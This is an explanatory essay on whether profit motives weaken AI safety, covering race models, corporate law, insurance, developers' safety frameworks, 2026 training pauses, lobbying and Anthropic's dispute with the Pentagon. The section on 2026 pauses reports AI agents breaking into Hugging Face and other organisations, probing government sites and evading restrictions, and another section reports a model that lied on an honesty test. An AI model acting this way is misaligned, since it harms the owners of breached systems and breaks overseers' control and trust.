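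These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that developers race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that real developers behave this way. It also leaves out harm to the public. Including it would widen the gap between what developers want and what society needs.

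Competition can delay a release as well as hasten it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release too early when being first brings an advantage, but may wait too long when they can learn from a rival's mistakes. Firms are more likely to wait when customers switch easily to a later, better product.

Evidence from people's behaviour is scarcer than evidence from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely players developed their technology. These analyses were not planned in advance, the race was short and simple, and unsafe choices put only the player at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure in the real market, where a company that delays a model for more testing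 may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

In models of competition between AI companies, firms have some incentives to be careful. These are weakest when firms have many rivals, gain a lot from being first and can hide their progress. The models don't support Just Security's broader claim that companies have "every incentive" to release ever more powerful AI systems with few safeguards.

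### Whether the law requires companies to maximise profit

US law expects directors to serve shareholders but leaves them to decide how. Some critics go further and say the law obliges companies to make as much money as possible for shareholders. Hinton said nearly this about Google in 2023.

Critics usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*. Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends, lower the price of his cars and employ more people, and two minority shareholders sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a company exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered Ford's company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. However, it refused to block his plan to expand the business, because judges "are not business experts".

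Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have more influence than Michigan's. They too have ruled against directors who openly rejected shareholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and eBay was a minority shareholder. The two men had adopted a defence against eBay to protect the site's culture of community service. The court struck it down because the directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not make it their policy to avoid increasing its value. Directors who sell control of a company must also generally seek the best available price for shareholders.

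Under the business judgment rule, courts won't overturn an everyday decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal conflict of interest, as long as it has some rational business purpose. A board that holds back a model for six months of tests can say that it wants to protect the company's reputation and avoid lawsuits. A shareholder who sued would have little chance of overturning that decision, even if the delay turned out to be expensive. The US Supreme Court said in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that corporate law does not make companies pursue profit "at the expense of everything else".

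Delaware law requires directors to pay some attention to safety. They may not knowingly break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board could face a similar claim if it never discussed the dangers of its models. But the duty is to have a monitoring system, not to reach any particular level of safety, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

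Directors of public benefit corporations have more discretion than directors of ordinary corporations. Delaware law requires them to weigh shareholders' interests, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Shareholders therefore have no legal claim merely because directors put safety ahead of some profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted this form.

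The form permits restraint more than it requires it. The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give to each interest, and it protects an informed, disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by the company's AI can't use this law to sue. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

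The claim that the law forces companies to put profit before safety is too strong, because the law lets a board choose to be careful or to hurry. Most of the pressure to put profit first comes from investors, even at public benefit corporations. Investors elect the directors and choose which companies to fund, and a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power has to convince them that it will earn the money back.

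### Customers, courts and insurers

Defenders of the market argue that customers such as banks and hospitals will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, protects confidential data and follows instructions. Work that makes a model safer in these ways also makes it a better product, which partly removes the trade-off between safety and winning in the race model.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds this kind of market discipline to a model of a race between two teams. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions or ignore them, but a team that ignores them may be found out and lose its market. The teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so if ignoring precautions doubles one team's speed while its rival stays careful, the faster team gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions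 and any prize for finishing first, ignoring precautions is then more profitable in a single round only if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

Critics reply that faults are likely to be exposed when they are frequent and visible, but not when they cause only rare catastrophes. If a model gets one answer in a hundred wrong, a business customer will notice within days. But if a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years. A competitor that is ten times safer has about a 99% chance. Most likely, neither will have caused a catastrophe, so customers won't be able to tell from their records which is safer.

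This is the critics' best reply, because it lets them concede that the market works for ordinary quality. It also explains how a company can improve its products every year while doing too little about their worst risks. Even a customer who could measure those risks might not pay to reduce them, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

Lawsuits and reputational damage can protect people who aren't customers. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and one large judgment can change a whole industry's behaviour. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced new safety features after families sued it over teenagers' suicides. Investors also dislike scandals, and skilled engineers can leave a company they consider reckless.

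Critics answer that these penalties usually come after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable when a company can learn from a small accident before a larger one happens, but not when the first accident is catastrophic. The threat of a lawsuit also stops growing once the damages exceed what the company has, as in the $1 billion example.

Reputation is similarly limited as an incentive for safety, because customers and governments might turn against the whole industry after a very large disaster. Careful competitors would then lose business too, so the careless company would bear only part of the commercial damage.

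Insurance could solve part of this problem, because insurers want to prevent claims. If the developer in the $1 billion example buys full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm, it pays $3 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The precaution now saves the developer $2 billion and is worth taking. Shavell shows that an insurer will push a company towards the right amount of care if it can check precautions cheaply.

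But the developer has little reason to buy that insurance. If it has $20 billion and takes no precaution, its expected loss without insurance is $0.6 billion. The other $2.4 billion of the $3 billion premium would cover harm it would never have had to pay for. Shavell finds that a party that isn't especially afraid of risk will buy no insurance in this situation.

Insurance may also make a company less careful if the insurer can't see what the company does. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can inspect, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is harder to judge. Similarly, an insurer could more easily check who has access to an AI developer's model files than whether the model will behave well in untested situations. Insurers also use past claims to price risks, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe.

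### Revenue, careless rivals and safety for sale

Profit can also pay for safety research. Researchers who study the most capable models need access to them and a lot of computing power, which companies with large revenues can provide. Charities depend on fewer sources of money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety lost a large source of grants.

Critics reply that the same revenue pays for faster development. Gan tests what happens if every developer devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because developers also raise the share they devote to making models more capable from 50% to 75%, the most they can. Under the common rule, devoting the same share to safety would lower the chance to about 4%.

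According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but can make it safer when there are few, because each firm can then afford to spend more on both speed and safety. The argument that revenue funds safety is therefore strongest for an industry with a few well-funded developers, which is also the kind of industry that competition authorities usually distrust.

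Executives who worry about AI often say they must keep developing it because careless companies would otherwise lead the field. If a careful developer stops, its customers and staff may move to competitors that test less. It also loses its influence over industry standards and its chance to show that safer methods work. A company that believes it is the most careful can therefore conclude that it has a duty to grow fast.

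In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, having one team fewer usually reduces the danger, which weighs against the argument that a more careful company should stay in the race. But all the teams in that model follow the same rule for choosing safety, so it can't represent a team that cares more than the rest. The argument for staying depends on whether the company really is more careful, and each competitor can say the same about itself. The argument also weakens if the company cuts its own tests to keep up, because it gradually loses the extra caution that justified its staying.

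How rivals respond matters too, and economists disagree about it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals will also slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the pace that a common rule would set, rivals slow only part of the way to it. If the prize for winning is small compared with the developers' other value, a slight slowdown by one makes the others speed up. Gan concludes that a single developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

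Gan's result only partly supports the executives, since it suggests that a company would achieve little by slowing alone, but not that racing does any good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a company or country that speeds up out of fear may create the rival it feared. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, if the two states are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. A careful developer can also slow down without leaving the race, by delaying a more dangerous model while it keeps selling its existing ones.

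The last argument for the market is that companies can sell safety itself. Cybersecurity became a large industry as break-ins grew more expensive, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks now earn billions of dollars by preventing them. Businesses could likewise pay for tools that test AI models, monitor AI agents or block dangerous requests. Sellers would learn quickly which tools customers find useful, while a charity may wait a year for its next grant decision. A developer could also charge more for its models if customers trusted them.

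Critics point out that companies buy cybersecurity mainly to protect themselves. A bank that pays for it avoids stolen money, angry customers and fines. The same bank would buy a tool that stops its chatbot from inventing interest rates, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model could escape human control. Even people who pay nothing would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so few customers will pay to reduce that risk unless it already costs them money. A testing company may also be reluctant to fail the developer that pays it, just as credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis were reluctant to give low ratings to the products of banks that paid them.

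## Whether companies keep safety commitments that cost them money

If commercial pressure works as the race models suggest, its effects should show when a company has to choose between keeping a safety promise and releasing a model. Frontier developers have put such promises in writing since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Companies have weakened some of these promises and may have broken others, but in 2026 several companies also held back models or training.

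### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of "if-then" rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

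Anthropic gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it can't, it must wait for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match their precautions before it continues. Neither situation is likely at present. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that leading US developers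 are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the first unlikely. A single careless competitor would rule out the second.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change on the day it was published. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which reported that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

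Anthropic mainly argued, as executives often do, that a careful developer who stops alone leaves careless rivals to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", in remarks that Futurism quotes. Gan's model partly supports this. But Anthropic writes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of a cost it expected in the future.

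Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less comfortable reason. The old rules, he said, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, his account shows how a strict promise can distort the measurements that trigger it when the people who measure also bear the cost. That is as good a reason to have somebody else do the measuring as it is to soften the promise.

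People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post quoted an earlier description of such promises: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The commenter admitted that this wasn't an explicit promise to pause alone, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for when rivals were careless. Anthropic's defenders are right about the text, but many readers took the promise as firm, and Anthropic benefited from the reputation it gained.

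The 2026 rewrite was the largest of several changes to Anthropic's safety policy. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also added thresholds over this period, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Each change has a plausible technical reason, but most changes to deadlines and required safeguards made the policy easier to follow.

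Commercial pressure is hard to separate from an honest change of mind here, because a company would rewrite its rules whether it learned they were badly designed or found them expensive. The direction of the changes is some evidence of pressure. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had loosened only the expensive rules, but it also loosened some that cost little, such as the testing interval.

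Anthropic has kept some of its promises. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards that its policy required for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The 2026 version of the policy requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. The company also aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated method of finding holes in those classifiers that worked at least as well as its paid outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. However, the company judged its own success, and none of these promises required it to stop training a model.

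### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

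Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on that clause. They worry that one careless release by a competitor could give OpenAI a reason to lower its requirements, and that other companies could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering theirs. The conditions limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has announced one, while they can't easily judge what it believes about overall risk.

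OpenAI added categories to the framework for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

Since February 2026, two of the leading developers have made the strictness of their safety commitments depend on what other developers do. In principle this can encourage caution, because careful competitors have less reason to fear losing ground if Anthropic has promised to match them. But this doesn't help when one developer refuses to take part, which is when a promise would matter most.

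### Disputes over broken promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations. Gallagher, who writes about its findings, argues that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Some of her four main cases are much stronger than others.

The clearest case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a framework promising not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. Because the limit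 was a number, outsiders could at least see that xAI had exceeded it and ask why.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how the wording of its Preparedness Framework is read. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher says that under the framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the risk that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure.

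Two outside analysts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release. OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but it makes the safeguard depend on something the company can't reliably test for, so the rule would be hard to apply even if everyone accepted that reading.

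The case against Google rests on an inference. The company had promised new risk tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the earlier tests still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found it safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google referred to tests of its predecessor. Google's account implies that it did the further tests but hadn't published them.

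The fourth case is about which promises a court could enforce. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner than the policy because it sets out levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it wants its own policy to concentrate on the most important measures and prefers to handle legal duties elsewhere. OpenAI similarly covers its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its Preparedness Framework describes practices that may go beyond them.

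This arrangement lets each company revise its more demanding document without breaking the law. The penalty for violating the other document is also small, with a maximum fine in California of $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, so the fine would have been less than half an hour's revenue.

The Midas Project looks for failures, so its list can't show how often companies keep their commitments. A developer that quietly delays a release to finish its tests rarely makes the news. But outsiders can detect a breach only if the company publishes enough to reveal it. xAI would have avoided criticism by promising less or by not publishing the score, which gives every developer a reason to write vague commitments.

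### Scores for whole companies

Researchers who score many companies against the same questions avoid part of that problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises companies made to the Biden administration into a detailed scoring guide and graded sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

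These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, even though it might have a good security reason for not disclosing it. Different methods can also produce different impressions of the same company. OpenAI has the best score, but the Midas Project accuses it of evading its own framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies graded got above a D for existential safety, which includes their plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses people. The panel grades companies on what it thinks they should do, so a company could keep every promise and still get a low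 grade.

Another kind of evidence is which risks companies choose to study in public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts.

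Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these subjects, or 67 papers after the researchers divided credit for jointly written work. Six of them concerned effects on users' behaviour, such as persuasion or flattery, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that documents its product's harms may create evidence for a lawsuit.

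The comparison with universities weakens that explanation. Their share was only slightly higher, at 6%, although they don't sell chatbots. They may have neglected the subject because companies keep the data to themselves. Strauss and colleagues also think that concern about existential risk drew researchers at both companies and universities towards studying how models behave in the laboratory. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12% for universities. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words and research that companies do privately. The study gives good evidence of a gap in public knowledge, but weaker evidence that profit caused it.

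### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026. In most cases something had already gone wrong.

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The next month OpenAI said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also began to rewrite its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported a wider pause, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

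Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | What came before |
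|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Wide release of its Mythos model | Its own judgement that the model was too dangerous |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training, for two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some training | Break-ins at three organisations |
| By September | Meta | A Muse model | Its own safety and security concerns |
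| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents that evaded restrictions or probed government sites |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests, after the summer's incidents |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | No incident, according to the company |

Defenders of the market would predict a pause after a public incident, because stopping may then be cheaper than continuing. These pauses still cost money, and they show that developers can stop training quickly when they want to. But they aren't evidence that a developer would stop for a danger that only its own staff could see.

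Anthropic's handling of Mythos is better evidence on whether companies keep safety commitments that cost them money. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports Amodei as saying that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate of the lost lead is his own.

The most recent and most disputed case is the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan for slower AI development and reports that Anthropic had already moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. An Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as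 saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and was not reacting to an incident. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some senior technical leaders, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards catch up. For 14 days after training a model that advances the field, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

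Tech Trenches doubts that these steps cost much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. It had already told investors about the delay in the October filing for its public share sale. It kept releasing products on time, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches concedes that the filing makes the delay itself credible, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

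Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that same day, which makes it impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors do reward caution, a listed developer is under less pressure than critics of the profit motive assume, and the delay was less of a sacrifice.

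Six weeks is substantial next to a lead of a few months, as Amodei argues, but it looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent part of the autumn inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a developer working at twice its old speed would still achieve in a year what used to take 92 weeks.

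METR's visit also suggests how outsiders could verify a pause. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same access as employees. They could check when training starts and which projects use a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay saying that anyone will check the 14 days.

The November delay went further than Anthropic's written policy required. In April the company had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore still paused after dropping its promise to do so, but staff and outsiders can no longer point to a rule and ask why it hasn't stopped. They now depend on the judgement of its executives, who could decide differently next year.

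Amodei claims more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. In October, replying to the AI regulation advocate Nathan Calvin, he cited the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the company's clash with the Pentagon over military use, among other examples. Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the abandoned promise to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that circumstances left the company little choice in several of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may accept real losses on particular decisions while still expanding as fast as it can. thezvi reaches much the same view in *On Dario’s Second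 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What companies ask of governments

Hinton complains that companies favour regulation until somebody proposes a particular rule. One test of this is SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

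Companies have been more supportive of narrower laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, in 2025. When New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and asked for a federal law as well. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which both companies were already doing, so the laws added little to their costs. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported.

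Political spending is more revealing in some ways, because it costs money and affects who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position, but he was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI said it supported. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

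Anthropic's lobbying has also been inconsistent. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, possibly including parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. In thezvi's judgement, the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Two days after the Politico report, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise the language on state law.

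Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in a November essay, which proposes mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders and a power to block the training of models that become more capable without becoming safer. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the draft may have been what the company thought Congress would pass. Critics suspect that the draft was what Anthropic wanted and that Amodei wrote the essay for the public.

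The essay names no bill or sponsor, so nobody can yet test whether Anthropic would support one. Unlike the laws Anthropic has endorsed so far, the rules Amodei proposes would slow the company's own releases. They would also slow its competitors and might burden smaller developers more than a company that has just raised $81 billion. If a legislator introduces a bill with those terms, Anthropic's lobbying records will show whether it supports the expensive parts.

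## Whether a company can limit what a military does with its AI

Companies can rewrite their own usage policies. OpenAI and Google loosened their military rules before the Pentagon began demanding "all lawful uses" clauses in autumn 2025. Anthropic kept two limits, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far on whether a company can enforce its terms on a military customer.

### How company rules on military use loosened

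In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The change allowed armed forces to use the models for work such as cybersecurity, and by December OpenAI was working with the arms company Anduril to develop defences against drones.

Google made a more specific promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Maven system. It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies that share their values should help governments protect national security.

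In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms gave these customers more freedom than the public, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

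Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. The department didn't treat the limits as a danger at first, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

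Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might one day remove that objection. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

Suppose an agency buys the location records of millions of phones from a data broker. Its analysts could never read them all, but a model could work out who attended which protest. If the purchase and the analysis are both legal, an "all lawful uses" clause allows both. Anthropic's clause could forbid them, though the two sides might still argue over how many people must be surveilled before it counts as "mass" surveillance.

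Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made the demand on Anthropic a general rule for Pentagon AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

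Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other federal agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

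Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the order.

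Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The reasons came from a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a March Washington Post report that the model was "deeply embedded in the military's systems". The phase-out period allowed this, but it is hard to believe officials feared imminent sabotage from software they were relying on in a war. The National Security Agency also began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, according to news reports that the California court cited.

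The department did move to other suppliers. In June, Michael said it had completed about two-thirds of the transition and was deploying OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks with little disruption, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

### A small contract and a large penalty

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself. In February 2026 its annualized revenue was about $14 billion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.7% of that revenue per year.

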